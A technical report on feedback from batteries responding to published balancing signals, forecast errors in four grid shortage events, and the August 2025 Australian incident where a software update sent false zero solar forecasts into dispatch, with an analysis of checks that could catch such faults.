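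The limit never took effect because the grid operators withdrew it over doubts about enforcement, in Netbeheer Nederland's letter of January 2026, *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid*. The rule would have applied only to units reacting to the balance delta, and the regulator could not see how anyone would identify them. A battery that speeds up because of the signal looks the same from outside as one correcting its owner's position, which the rule would have allowed. The operators promised a broader proposal later in 2026.

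Switching the signal off would be simpler, but TenneT rejected that because it would have to buy more reserve to replace the help it now gets cheaply. Companies might also keep reacting without the signal. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) found that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the law forbids it, because the prices make it profitable. Without timely data, they have to guess whether the grid has too little power or too much.

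### Where the benefit turns into a cost

The best evidence for Belgium is a simulation in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026), which combines 2023 market data with batteries that react to the published price. For each minute, the program calculates the reserve Elia would need and the resulting price, passes that price to the batteries after a delay, and feeds their response back into the imbalance.

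The first 200 MW of batteries cut Elia's balancing costs by about 12.5%. Beyond that the saving shrank, and from 450 MW the costs were higher than with no added batteries, because Elia had to pay for reserve to counter the overshoots. The batteries were still profitable at that point, so their owners had no financial reason to stop.

The exact turning point depends on how the simulated batteries behave. Each one runs at full power as soon as the price passes its threshold, regardless of how short the grid is or how the battery itself affects the price. The model also leaves out reserve shared with neighbouring countries. More cautious battery control would probably raise the turning point, and Bruninx and colleagues suggest that grid operators encourage it. But *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) modelled two companies that learn from experience whether to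 respond, and even under idealised conditions a significant share of the learned outcomes overshot the original imbalance.

Batteries that switch fully on at a price threshold also break the convergence condition. Near the threshold, a tiny change in price can set off hundreds of megawatts, so no finite ε describes the response. The Belgian price formula can add to the problem. According to Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025), the price stays at the wholesale level while the imbalance is within 25 MW of zero, but can jump once the imbalance passes that limit. A change of one or two megawatts in the imbalance can therefore trigger a large reaction.

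Elia treats oscillation as a risk in this document and gives no measurements of actual swings. One formula under consideration would replace the jump with a gradual transition. Another would weight the prices of different reserves by the volumes used, so a small amount of very expensive reserve could no longer set the whole price. In the simulation, the second formula gave the lowest costs with 300 MW of batteries or more, but the existing one did better with fewer batteries. Elia also wants large batteries to sell their flexibility as reserve, which would put them under its direct instructions.

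The feedback can also magnify an ordinary forecast error. Elia orders some of its slower reserve before the quarter-hour begins, based on a forecast of the imbalance. If the forecast shortage doesn't appear, this reserve creates a surplus, and faster reserve has to offset it. Batteries responding to the high price set by the first order then add to the surplus. Elia's answer is to keep unnecessary orders from influencing the price. The problem could become more common because joining the European trading platform for this reserve means ordering it 11 minutes ahead instead of 4, based on an older forecast.

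### RAND's simulated grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reports another way that operators can harm the whole system even when each acts sensibly. The operators in its model of a grid are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Every operator's payoff falls when total production and consumption don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change its amount. It usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally picks a bad one.

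The model represents AI as a set of advantages, tested one at a time. The advantage that caused trouble let operators with AI choose any feasible amount, while the others could only choose amounts near their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled operators of each kind. With one or three, the grid's overall score rose and stayed high. With six or more, a growing number of runs dropped to a much worse state.

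Occasional bad choices caused the decline. An operator with a wide range could make a very large mistake, which the next operator to move often could not offset. Restricted operators made mistakes small enough for others to correct. Making AI-enabled operators faster, better connected or more likely to pick the best option did not produce the same decline. The model does not represent confusion among operators, although RAND's popular summary describes those without AI struggling to make sense of the others' moves.

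Restricting the AI-enabled operators to nearby amounts prevented the collapse. The score settled at about −970,000, which is far better than in the collapsed state (about −4.5 million) but far worse than the average of about −15,000 with a single unrestricted operator of each kind. The scores are abstract, so they can't be converted into money or blackouts.

These simulations are weak evidence about AI on real grids. They include no shared forecast, overloaded lines or cascading failures, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. In their version of that model, where every operator had the full range, runs also fell into the bad state, so the result depends more on the size of the moves than on AI.

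### Why checking one forecast or one device isn't enough

Unlike a common-cause error, the battery example doesn't start with a fault that someone could find. Every published figure would pass an input check, because each is a correct measurement of the previous round. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would show large errors and make the forecasting model look faulty, but retraining it on the latest outcomes would only repeat the loop that causes the swings. The problem would also be hard to detect with a test for steady bias, because the errors keep changing sign.

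Inspecting the devices would not reveal the problem either. Each of the three fleets follows the same rule as the single fleet that settles down. In the first round, each supplies 120 MW towards a 240 MW shortage, which on its own would have helped. The harm depends on how many other fleets respond, and no single fleet's records contain that number. A trial with one battery would not reveal the problem for the same reason.

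Even data for the whole grid can hide the effect of automated responses if the data are too coarse. In the Belgian simulation, adding batteries clearly changed the one-minute imbalances but left the 15-minute averages almost the same, because surpluses and shortages within each quarter-hour cancelled out. For example, a grid that is 500 MW short for half of the period and has a 500 MW surplus for the other half has an average imbalance of zero. Prices and payments depend on these averages, so financial records can look normal even when the grid is swinging between shortage and surplus.

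TenneT found its swings by comparing one-minute figures with quarter-hour averages and by comparing several users' measurements with each other. An operator could also estimate the total response directly by tracking how much the imbalance moves after each change in the signal. That estimate would need regular updates because every new battery that follows the signal adds to the response.

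## Power shortages in which the forecast was wrong

After a grid operator cuts off customers, an official inquiry often compares the forecast with what happened. Inquiries into four shortages reached very different conclusions about how much the forecast was to blame. Forecast errors were a main cause in South Australia in February 2017 and one of several causes in the eastern United States in December 2022. In California in August 2020, the operator's day-ahead forecast was nearly right. In Louisiana in May 2025, the local utility found that forecast errors did not contribute.

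People, rather than automated systems, decided to cut off customers in all four cases. The cases therefore show how a wrong forecast affects a grid, but only partly what automation adds to those effects.

### South Australia, 8 February 2017

At 8:00 on 8 February 2017, a very hot day in South Australia, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) expected to have at least 536 MW to spare that evening. Ten hours later it ordered load shedding, according to its *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017). Times are in market time, which is half an hour behind Adelaide's clocks.

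According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2017), demand was 3,046 MW in the half-hour ending at 18:00. That was 386 MW more than the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had forecast 12 hours earlier, and 312 MW (about 10%) more than it had forecast four hours earlier. Wind farms generated about 100 MW, less than the 175 to 200 MW AEMO had expected for the early evening. Plant owners also withdrew 115 MW of capacity during the afternoon because of technical problems.

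The error in the forecast made four hours ahead mattered most because half of the Pelican Point gas power station, about 235 MW, was idle and needed four hours' notice to start. To have it running by 18:00, someone had to request it by 14:00, when the forecast still showed enough supply. The price forecast also gave the station's owner, Engie, no reason to start it. The forecast price for 18:00 was $579 per megawatt-hour, and the actual price was $13,160.

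AEMO also issues reserve warnings, but it calculates them from the same demand forecast. At level 1, two failures in a row could lead to load shedding. At level 2, a single failure could, and AEMO may order plants to start. At level 3, load shedding is imminent or has begun. AEMO forecast level 1 at 15:18 but never forecast level 2 or 3, mainly because of the forecast errors, according to the regulator. It announced level 2 at 17:13, after that level had begun.

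At 17:25 Murraylink, a cable that brings power from Victoria, was carrying over 100 MW more than its limit of 78 MW. AEMO had 30 minutes to correct this. It called Engie at 17:39 and learned that the idle unit had no gas and would need four hours. At 18:01 Engie revised its estimate to full output by 19:45, which was still too late. At 18:03 AEMO ordered a cut of 100 MW.

The local network company, SA Power Networks, then cut about 300 MW. About two-thirds of this came from an error in its load-shedding software, which was unrelated to the forecast and took effect after people had approved the correct amount. AEMO noticed the excess within minutes, but the last customers got their power back only at 19:08.

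Plant problems and a poor forecast both contributed to the original 100 MW cut, and their shares can't be neatly separated. Without the plant problems that afternoon, the grid would have had 115 MW more, which might have been enough. With a better forecast, AEMO could have called on Pelican Point in time. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented the cut.

Events the following day support the second half of that argument. According to AEMO's *NEM Event* (2017), demand peaked at 3,041 MW, almost the same as the day before, but the forecasts had shown a level 2 shortage since the previous evening. AEMO ordered the idle Pelican Point unit to run at 15:05, and nobody lost power. The comparison isn't perfect, because wind power was higher, at 182 to 385 MW, and everyone was more alert after the blackout.

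An early warning doesn't always prevent a power cut. AEMO's *System Event Report New South Wales, 10 February 2017* (2017) shows that AEMO had warned of low reserves in the state three days ahead but still had to cut 290 MW of supply to an aluminium smelter for an hour.

The regulator also criticised AEMO's monitoring. The temperature forecasts that fed the demand model had been too low for most of the time since midday, and AEMO apparently wasn't checking their accuracy. On 8 February, the half-hour-ahead forecast was 84 MW too low at 16:00 and 103 MW too low at 16:30. Two such errors in a row would now trigger a staff review, because both exceed AEMO's 50 MW threshold for South Australia. But a review at 16:30 could still have been too late to start Pelican Point.

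### California, August 2020

California's grid operator, CAISO, told utilities to cut power to customers in rotation on the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States. Hundreds of thousands lost power for about an hour, according to Greentech Media's *Report Cites Planning, Market Failures at Root of California's Rolling Blackouts*.

CAISO's day-ahead forecast was at most a minor factor in the blackouts. Energy-Storage.news' *California power outage report says generation-plus-storage crucial to prevent it happening again* lists the figures. For 14 August, CAISO forecast a peak of 46,257 MW, and demand reached 46,797 MW, so the forecast was 1.2% too low. For 15 August, it was 567 MW too high. For 17 August, it was 4,673 MW too high, and there were no rotating blackouts that day. Some of that gap may reflect the response to the emergency the governor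 had declared the day before.

An older forecast did more harm. California's planners estimate the August peak months ahead and require enough capacity to cover it with a margin. FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) lists a planned peak of 44.7 gigawatts (GW) and a required capacity of 51.4 GW. The 6.7 GW margin had to cover both unexpected demand and broken plants.

On 14 August, demand exceeded the planned peak by 2.1 GW and 5.4 GW of plant was out of service, a total of 7.5 GW. On 15 August, the excess demand was 0.3 GW and the outages were 6.5 GW, a total of 6.8 GW. The error in the planning forecast therefore made up over a quarter of the total on the first day and less than a twentieth on the second.

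This calculation uses the hour of highest demand, but the most difficult hour came later. According to CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis*, demand on 14 August peaked at 16:56, while demand minus wind and solar output peaked at 18:51, as the sun was going down. A perfect forecast of the afternoon peak would not have fixed the problem CAISO found, which was that the planning targets had not kept up with the need for power in the early evening.

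CAISO concluded that the blackouts had several causes, including practices in the day-ahead market. Electricity retailers estimate their customers' demand and bid for that amount. If their estimates are too low, the market can schedule too little supply even when CAISO's own forecast is right. UCAN, a consumer group, argued in testimony that some retailers received their customers' meter data too late to forecast well. The final official analysis, which UCAN cites, also recommended that retailers get usage data more often.

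Forecast errors outside California may have contributed too. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, found in its *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* that many operators had underestimated the next day's temperature and peak demand, and that operators struggled to find enough generation. California was relying on power from other states, so errors there may have reduced how much it could buy.

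### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

The National Weather Service flagged severe cold on 14 December 2022, more than a week ahead. Operators in the eastern United States knew it was coming, but their demand forecasts were still far too low. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined 64 forecasts of peak demand that eight operators made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of these operators normally aim for about 3%.

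Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures and still got demand wrong, so the weather forecast was only part of the problem. Most of the models had learned from three years of data with few or no examples of extreme cold on a holiday weekend, so these conditions were a distribution shift. Most operators expected the holiday to lower demand, but it didn't. In severe cold, heat pumps need help from electric resistance heaters, and a home's hourly demand at −10°F (−23°C) can be up to four times its demand at freezing point.

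The operators' expectations about supply were even further off. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable. Together with plants already out of service, that came to 18% of the capacity expected for the winter. Equipment froze, gas supplies fell and machinery broke down. Over 75% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the plants' documented minimum operating temperatures.

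PJM, the largest operator affected, forecast demand of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but actual demand was about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. Between 8:00 and 17:00 that day, PJM also lost about 20,000 MW of generation to plant failures, more than twice the forecast error of about 9,000 MW.

Elsewhere, operators had to cut off customers. Staff at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, use a ten-day forecast to decide on power purchases and plant output (TVA, 2023). By 8:00 on 23 December, TVA had lost nearly 6,000 MW of generation, equal to almost a fifth of its peak demand. That morning it ordered load shedding (deliberate power cuts) for the first time in its history, and it did so again the next day. Operators across the region cut over 5,400 MW in total, the largest controlled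 cut ever recorded on the eastern grid.

The utilities usually protected themselves by buying power from a neighbour, but the storm hit the neighbours too. A Kentucky utility, LG&E/KU, was importing 400 MW from PJM until PJM needed the power itself and stopped the supply at 16:29 on 23 December. TVA then supplied 400 MW, but had to stop at about 18:00. LG&E/KU started cutting off customers at 17:58.

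A more accurate forecast didn't guarantee a better outcome. LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, had added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the lowest average errors for 24 December. Santee Cooper still had to cut off customers that morning, after losing more than 800 MW of generation. PJM avoided load shedding, although its forecast from early on 23 December was 8.6% too low for the next morning's peak, according to Sotkiewicz's presentation on its performance.

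Even so, counting megawatts may understate the forecast's role, because the forecast may have caused some of the plant failures. FERC and NERC found that many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and that no gas was available by the time operators told them to run. A higher demand forecast would have given operators a reason to schedule more of these plants earlier, while gas was still on sale. An inquiry would record such a plant as a fuel failure, even if a low forecast was the reason it had no fuel. FERC and NERC do not estimate how many plants lacked fuel for this reason.

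### Louisiana, May 2025

On 25 May 2025 MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, told two utilities in Louisiana to cut about 600 MW of load. MISO blamed "higher-than-expected demand" along with plant and line outages, in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association. About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

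The later inquiry dropped the first part of that explanation. Entergy Louisiana (2025), one of the two utilities, reported that temperatures were close to the forecast and that forecast errors did not contribute. It blamed planned and unplanned plant outages and storm damage to a major power line two months earlier. Entergy had an interest in defending its own work, but MISO's account also changed. In *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), MISO told the state regulator that this was a transmission emergency, not a shortage of generating capacity. Power was available elsewhere, but the remaining lines couldn't carry enough of it to the New Orleans area.

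### Why forecast errors and plant failures coincide

| Event | Demand forecast error | Plant or line trouble | Customers cut off | Defence that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 8 February 2017 | 312 MW (10%) too low, four hours ahead | 115 MW withdrawn that afternoon | About 300 MW (100 MW ordered) | Reserve warnings based on the same forecast |
| California, 14 August 2020 | 540 MW (1.2%) too low, one day ahead | 5,400 MW out of service | Hundreds of thousands of customers over two evenings | Planning margin, which didn't cover the early evening |
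| Eastern US, 23–24 December 2022 | 11.25% and 8.51% on average, mostly too low | 90,500 MW unexpectedly unavailable | Over 5,400 MW | Imports from neighbours |
| Louisiana, 25 May 2025 | None that contributed, according to Entergy | Plant outages and a damaged line | About 600 MW | Lines into the area |

In the first three cases, extreme weather increased demand and also reduced supply. Heat makes people use more air conditioning and lowers the output of gas plants, as it did at Torrens Island in South Australia. Cold increases heating demand and freezes equipment. The demand forecast is therefore most likely to be too low on the days when reserves are smallest.

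Treating high demand and plant failures as unrelated can make a shortage look far too unlikely. Suppose demand is 10% above forecast on one day in 100, and a fifth of all plants fail on one day in 100. If the two are independent, they happen on the same day about once in 27 years, but if the same cold spells cause both, they could coincide as often as once every 100 days.

Forecasts can fail badly even when their average record is good. Between 1 and 23 December 2022, PJM's error for the daily peak exceeded its 3% target on only one day, so its average error for those weeks would have looked acceptable. The 64 forecasts for Elliott all concern the same two days of one storm, which makes them weaker evidence than 64 forecasts of separate events would be. They show how badly forecasts can fail together, but not how often.

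### What automation would have changed

Software that relied on the same forecasts would also have failed to act. In South Australia, a program following AEMO's 14:00 demand forecast would have left Pelican Point idle, as people did. During Winter Storm Elliott, human judgement may even have helped, because some operators adjusted their forecasts by hand to make them more realistic.

After Murraylink exceeded its limit, AEMO spent 38 minutes looking for alternatives to cutting off customers, which was longer than the rules allowed. A program could have cut them off within seconds. But the cable exceeded its limit again at about 19:00, for less than 30 minutes, and AEMO didn't need to order another cut. A program that acted as soon as the cable passed its limit would have blacked out customers a second time unnecessarily.

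## Checking a forecast before it is used

In all four of those shortages, a person decided to cut off customers. But on 19 August 2025, false forecasts went into Australia's dispatch software without anyone reviewing them. A company that supplies self-forecasts for wind and solar plants had updated its software, and the update set the forecasts of 34 plants to zero in the middle of the day. The grid's frequency then left its normal range for about 19 minutes. AEMO allows a plant's self-forecasts into dispatch only after they have passed weeks of accuracy tests.

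### Half an hour of false zeros

The table shows the event in market time. It combines AEMO's figures, as quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), with readings from WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike* (2025). Each five-minute dispatch interval is named after the time it ends.

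| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:44 | Frequency is 50.03 Hz in New South Wales (the normal range ends at 50.15 Hz) |
| 11:45 | Forecasts of zero start to affect dispatch |
| Interval ending 11:55 | The total solar forecast is 3,406 MW, down from 5,167 MW ten minutes earlier |
| 11:52:44 | Frequency passes 50.15 Hz |
| 12:06 | Frequency peaks at 50.21 Hz |
| Interval ending 12:10 | AEMO requires 400 MW of the reserve that corrects high frequency, up from a typical 210 MW |
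| 12:11:08 | Frequency falls back below 50.15 Hz |
| Interval ending 12:15 | The solar forecast is back at its earlier level |

The dispatch software set the expected output of the 34 plants to zero and called on other plants to replace them. But the sun was still shining, and many of the 34 kept generating at about their previous level. The grid therefore received power from both these plants and their replacements.

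Under Australian rules, a wind or solar plant has to stay at or below its target only when dispatch attaches a cap to it. Otherwise it may produce whatever the weather permits. WattClarity's *Unit deviations from target on Tuesday 19th August 2025* (2025) shows a solar farm that was under a cap just before the fault. The cap disappeared when the farm's forecast and target dropped to zero, probably because AEMO regards a plant as held back only if its target is below its forecast.

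Estimates of the surplus differ a little. McArdle's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025) quotes AEMO's figure of about 1,550 MW. AEMO's quarterly frequency report gives about 1,700 MW "at one point". Four-second data in WattClarity's *Three broader questions (re)triggered by the Frequency Spike* (2025) show wind and solar plants about 1,500 MW off target during four intervals. The highest figure is probably a momentary peak, and the others are probably closer to an average.

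Frequency rose no further because other plants produced less than their targets. In the four-second data, their shortfall nearly matches the wind and solar surplus. Coal plants, hydro plants and batteries accounted for most of the shortfall, and several solar farms in Queensland and New South Wales also reduced output.

That response used up reserve which the grid might have needed for something else. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) warns that a plant or line failure during such an error could cascade into a severe incident, and that a large error left uncorrected could by itself keep pushing the frequency up or down until the system failed. AEMO plans to study the risk in its 2027 review. (The 2026 report puts the time outside the normal range at about 15 minutes. The quarterly report's 1,139 seconds, or 19 minutes, fits the measured readings better.)

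### How the fault came to light

The forecast provider found the error and withdrew all its self-forecasts. AEMO's system then switched automatically to AEMO's own wind and solar forecasts, which restored sensible figures for dispatch. Meanwhile, AEMO had increased the reserve, which helped contain the frequency but did not correct the false forecasts.

AEMO also automatically checks whether plants follow their targets, but this time the check came late and mostly flagged the wrong plants. It flagged five solar farms for producing too much, none of them before the interval ending 12:15, when the frequency was already returning to normal. It also flagged nine coal units and batteries for producing too little, which were presumably correcting the surplus. Because the check compares output with the target, a wrong target can cause it to flag plants that are helping the grid.

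The automatic switch to AEMO's forecasts could have prevented most of the trouble if it had happened at 11:45. It didn't happen because the system had a forecast of zero from each plant, and zero is a valid number. If the update had crashed the provider's software so that it sent nothing, dispatch would probably have used AEMO's forecasts from the start, and the crash would have done less harm than the false zeros did.

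Afterwards, AEMO kept using its own forecasts for the affected plants until it was satisfied that the risk had passed. The provider changed how it introduces new software.

### The tests a self-forecast has to pass

AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) describes a trial in which a plant sends its self-forecasts to AEMO's live system for at least eight full weeks before dispatch can use them. The trial tests the forecasts with real weather and communication links, without affecting the grid.

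AEMO then checks that forecasts arrived at least 10 seconds before the interval began in at least 95% of intervals. At least 60% of intervals must also have usable data. An interval's data is usable only if the plant was free to produce all it could, or if it sent a separate measurement of what it could have produced. For solar farms, AEMO leaves out the night, because zero output is easy to forecast and would distort the comparison.

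The accuracy test uses two measures. For n intervals with forecasts f and actual outputs a, they are

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |f − a|

root-mean-square error = √[(1/n) × Σ (f − a)²].

The self-forecast must match or beat AEMO's forecast for the same plant on both measures. If it fails, AEMO adds a week of data and repeats the test, up to a total of 16 weeks.

Once a self-forecast is in use, AEMO repeats the accuracy test every week over the previous one, four and eight weeks. The forecast stays in use if it passes for any one of these periods. If it fails for all three, AEMO stops using it until the next weekly test. If there is too little data to judge, its status does not change.

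This procedure is sound for ordinary error and steady bias. It compares two forecasts of the same output under the same weather, so a windy month can't make a forecaster look worse than it is. It also gives AEMO a reason beyond the provider's assurances to prefer the self-forecast.

### Why the zeros got through

The procedure requires each forecast to be within a range from zero up to the plant's registered capacity. Zero has to be allowed because it is the right forecast for a solar farm at night or a plant that has just broken down. This rule alone would also allow a forecast of full output for a solar farm at midnight.

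The eight-week trial offered no protection either, because it had tested the provider's earlier software. AEMO assesses a plant's self-forecast as a whole and doesn't distinguish between the models behind it. It expects plant owners to test a new model before submitting it, but its procedure doesn't describe a new trial for updates, so the new version was in effect used under the old version's approval.

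Averaging over a week or more also dilutes a short, extreme error. Suppose a solar farm's self-forecast normally has a mean absolute error of 3 MW and a root-mean-square error of 6 MW, while the corresponding errors for AEMO's forecast are 3.5 MW and 7 MW. The self-forecast then reads zero for six intervals while the farm produces 100 MW. The results below assume 204 daytime intervals in each day's test.

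| Test period | Mean absolute error (limit 3.5 MW) | Root-mean-square error (limit 7 MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.4 MW | 8.8 MW | Fail |
| Four weeks | 3.1 MW | 6.8 MW | Pass |
| Eight weeks | 3.1 MW | 6.4 MW | Pass |

The fault hardly changes the mean absolute error. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses and does reveal the fault over one week, but the farm stays in dispatch because it passes the test for the longer periods. A forecaster with a smaller accuracy advantage over AEMO's forecasts could fail for all three periods. The outcome therefore depends on how good the forecasts were before the fault, which has little to do with how dangerous the fault was.

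Even if the forecast had been certain to fail AEMO's test, the failure would have come too late. Test weeks normally end at midnight on Monday, and the zeros appeared on Tuesday 19 August, less than 12 hours after one test week had ended and more than six days before the next would end.

AEMO tests each plant separately and deals only with the plant's owner, not with the forecasting company. The good records of 34 plants therefore looked like independent evidence of reliability, although a single software update could cause errors in all 34 forecasts, which is known as a common-cause error.

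The procedure relies on control room staff to catch sudden faults. They watch for "gross errors" and may suppress a self-forecast that is causing a security problem, or could cause one, without contacting the owner first. The procedure gives no numerical definition of a gross error, no time limit for spotting one and no automatic trigger. The following week, AEMO repeats the accuracy test and restores the forecast if it passes. In the example above, that would put the farm's self-forecast back into dispatch whether or not anyone had repaired the software. In August AEMO was more cautious and waited until it was satisfied with the repair.

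### What other checks would have seen at 11:45

An automatic check has to tell a false zero from a real drop in output, using only what is known when the forecast arrives. Three cases at an imaginary solar farm show why this is difficult. In each, the farm was producing 80 MW until a moment ago.

| Case | Output now | Previous self-forecast | New self-forecast | AEMO's forecast | Output five minutes later |
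|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 80 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Thick cloud approaching | 80 MW | 80 MW | 30 MW | 75 MW | 30 MW |
| Farm has just lost its grid connection | 0 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

*Comparison with live output* shows a gap of 80 MW for the fault, 50 MW for the cloud and none for the lost connection. An alarm set at 60 MW would give the right answer in all three cases. But it would also go off for a denser cloud and miss a fault that halved the forecast instead of erasing it. The check is least reliable when a forecast is most valuable, because a forecast that always matched current output would add nothing to the meter reading.

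The check also has to allow for plants whose output is capped. A farm capped at 20 MW may correctly forecast 80 MW, because the forecast is supposed to ignore limits that AEMO manages through dispatch. The check would have to use the farm's separate estimate of what it could produce, or respond only to forecasts far below output.

*A limit on the rate of change* compares the new forecast with the previous one. It would have flagged the fault at 11:45, but it can't distinguish the fault from the lost connection, because the forecast falls by 80 MW in both. A simple version would also miss the fault at 11:50, when the forecast stayed at zero, and then flag the return to correct forecasts. Comparing each new forecast with the last accepted one works better, but after a real breakdown the check would keep rejecting a correct zero until something else confirmed it.

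A check for *agreement between sources* compares the self-forecast with AEMO's. This would have been easy on 19 August, since AEMO's forecasts were available throughout. Under the existing rules, dispatch doesn't make this comparison. A plant may send forecasts from several providers, each with a priority number, and dispatch uses the highest-priority forecast that nobody has suppressed, however much it differs from the others.

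This check can reject the better forecast. Plants are allowed to use self-forecasts because these are at least as accurate as AEMO's, and a more accurate self-forecast will usually differ from AEMO's. In the cloud example, the two forecasts differ by 45 MW, so the check might replace the right forecast with the wrong one. Comparing a farm with its neighbours has a similar weakness, since nearby farms can also differ. Renew Economy's *Frequency penalties are costing some solar farms millions* describes three solar farms near Kerang in Victoria on 3 November 2025. One was paying more than $2 per megawatt-hour in penalties for disturbing the frequency, another was earning about as much in rewards, and the third was paying just under $1. Julian de Hoog, who founded a solar forecasting company and compiled the figures, attributes such differences to forecasting and operating decisions.

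The clearest sign of a fault would probably have been many plants' forecasts changing at once. The solar forecast for the mainland fell by a third in ten minutes, while farms in every mainland region were producing more than their targets. A bank of cloud doesn't reach Queensland and South Australia in the same few minutes, and it rarely reduces a solar farm's output to exactly zero. Self-forecasts have to leave out the effects of low prices and full power lines, so neither should explain the drop. Solar forecasts also fall to zero together every evening, so a rule based on this sign would need to account for the sun's position.

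This check needs a way to group the plants. AEMO expects each self-forecast to carry an identification number for the model that produced it, so it may already have part of the necessary information. The check can't detect a fault at a single plant. At least two solar farms were each up to 150 MW off target that day, and either one alone would have looked like a local problem.

### Waiting one interval for proof

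The cases in the table are hard to tell apart when the forecast arrives, but five minutes later they can be distinguished by the farm's actual output. A forecast of zero was wrong if the farm is still producing 80 MW, and a forecast of 30 MW was right if output has fallen to 30 MW. A check could therefore accept one surprising forecast and reject the next if the first has just proved badly wrong.

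On 19 August such a rule could have started replacing false forecasts at about 11:50, nearly three minutes before the frequency left its normal range. Some of the forecasts may have dropped only in the second interval, and the rule would not have caught those for another five minutes. It would still probably have prevented most of the half hour of error, and it would not have blocked a correct warning of cloud.

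The drawback is that the first false forecast always gets through. A surplus of 1,550 MW may be tolerable for five minutes if enough plants can reduce output. To avoid that risk, an operator can add the test for many plants at once and act on its result immediately, while using the slower rule for a surprising forecast at one plant.

### What a false alarm costs

Even a very good check raises false alarms when it examines enough forecasts. Thirty-four plants produce 9,792 five-minute forecasts a day. A check that wrongly rejects one good forecast in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms a day.

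Ten false alarms a day would be intolerable if each one stopped dispatch until a person had looked at it, but most would do little harm if an alarm only replaced the self-forecast with AEMO's for five minutes. If each false alarm added an error of 45 MW, as in the cloud example, ten would add up to 450 MW-intervals a day (megawatts of error multiplied by the number of intervals). The August fault came to about 9,300 MW-intervals, or 1,550 MW over six intervals. By this measure, three weeks of false alarms would do as much damage as the fault.

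Ten scattered false alarms do much less harm than their total in megawatts suggests. An isolated error of 45 MW is well within the 210 MW of reserve that AEMO typically holds against high frequency, and errors of about that size are a normal part of running a grid with solar power. An error of 1,550 MW is more than seven times that reserve.

Wrongly rejecting accurate forecasts does more harm when it happens at many plants at once. If a real weather front were about to cross ten solar farms, a check that rejected all ten forecasts could cause the dispatch system to schedule 450 MW that the farms would not produce. Solar output changes suddenly often enough for this to be a practical concern. According to Renew Economy, solar farms in eastern Australia paid 32% of the frequency penalties between June 2025 and April 2026 while producing 8.7% of the electricity. A check that covers many plants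 should therefore test for patterns that weather can't produce, such as exact zeros in distant states, and should not reject forecasts because of the size of the drop alone.

### When the comparison itself is missing or wrong

All these checks compare the forecast with something else, which can also fail. At 16:00 on 11 March 2025, AEMO's own wind and solar forecasting systems stopped producing five-minute forecasts and did not recover until about 09:40 the next day. In *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025*, Corbet (2025) found that about 3,668 MW of available generation appeared to switch to a substitute forecast, which assumes that a plant will keep producing what it produces now.

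Self-forecasts seem to have continued normally during that outage. When AEMO's forecasts are missing, it is probably better to compare self-forecasts with live output, allowing a wider tolerance because live output is a cruder guide. Rejecting every self-forecast without a matching one from AEMO would have discarded them all and extended the failure to plants it had not affected. If they had all been accepted unchecked, the grid would have been exposed for almost 18 hours to the kind of fault that occurred in August.

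Live output readings can also be wrong. AEMO's *Intermittent generator forum session 2* (2020) lists plant signals that are poor in quality, wrongly configured or don't reflect conditions at the site. If a wind or solar farm loses its grid connection while a faulty signal still shows 80 MW, a check against live output will reject a correct forecast of zero.

AEMO's own forecasts use the same signals, so one bad signal can distort both AEMO's forecast and the comparison with live output. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Similarly, a majority vote among three sources doesn't help much if two of them rely on the same meter.

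### Testing the update before the grid depends on it

A software fault does the least harm if it is found before the new version controls anything. The provider could have run the update alongside the old version for a day and compared their forecasts, much as AEMO does in its eight-week trial. The forecasts would have differed completely at midday. An overnight trial might have missed the fault, because zero is the correct forecast for a solar farm at night.

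A parallel run can miss faults that appear only when the new version takes over, such as an error in its connection to AEMO. The provider could limit the damage from such faults by updating a few plants first. The surplus on 19 August averaged about 46 MW per affected plant, so updating two average plants first would have caused an error of about 90 MW, less than half the usual reserve. Starting with two of the largest farms could have caused an error of 300 MW, so the choice of plants matters. AEMO says only that the provider made immediate changes to its deployment process and planned further improvements, so it isn't clear whether the provider now tests new versions in parallel or updates a few plants first.

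Both precautions delay good updates along with bad ones. If the old version has a serious flaw, plants keep receiving poor forecasts while the new one is tested, so a provider may reasonably want a faster route for urgent repairs. But urgent repairs are made in a hurry, so it still makes sense to install them at a few plants first, where an hour of daylight can be enough to see whether the new version sends zeros.

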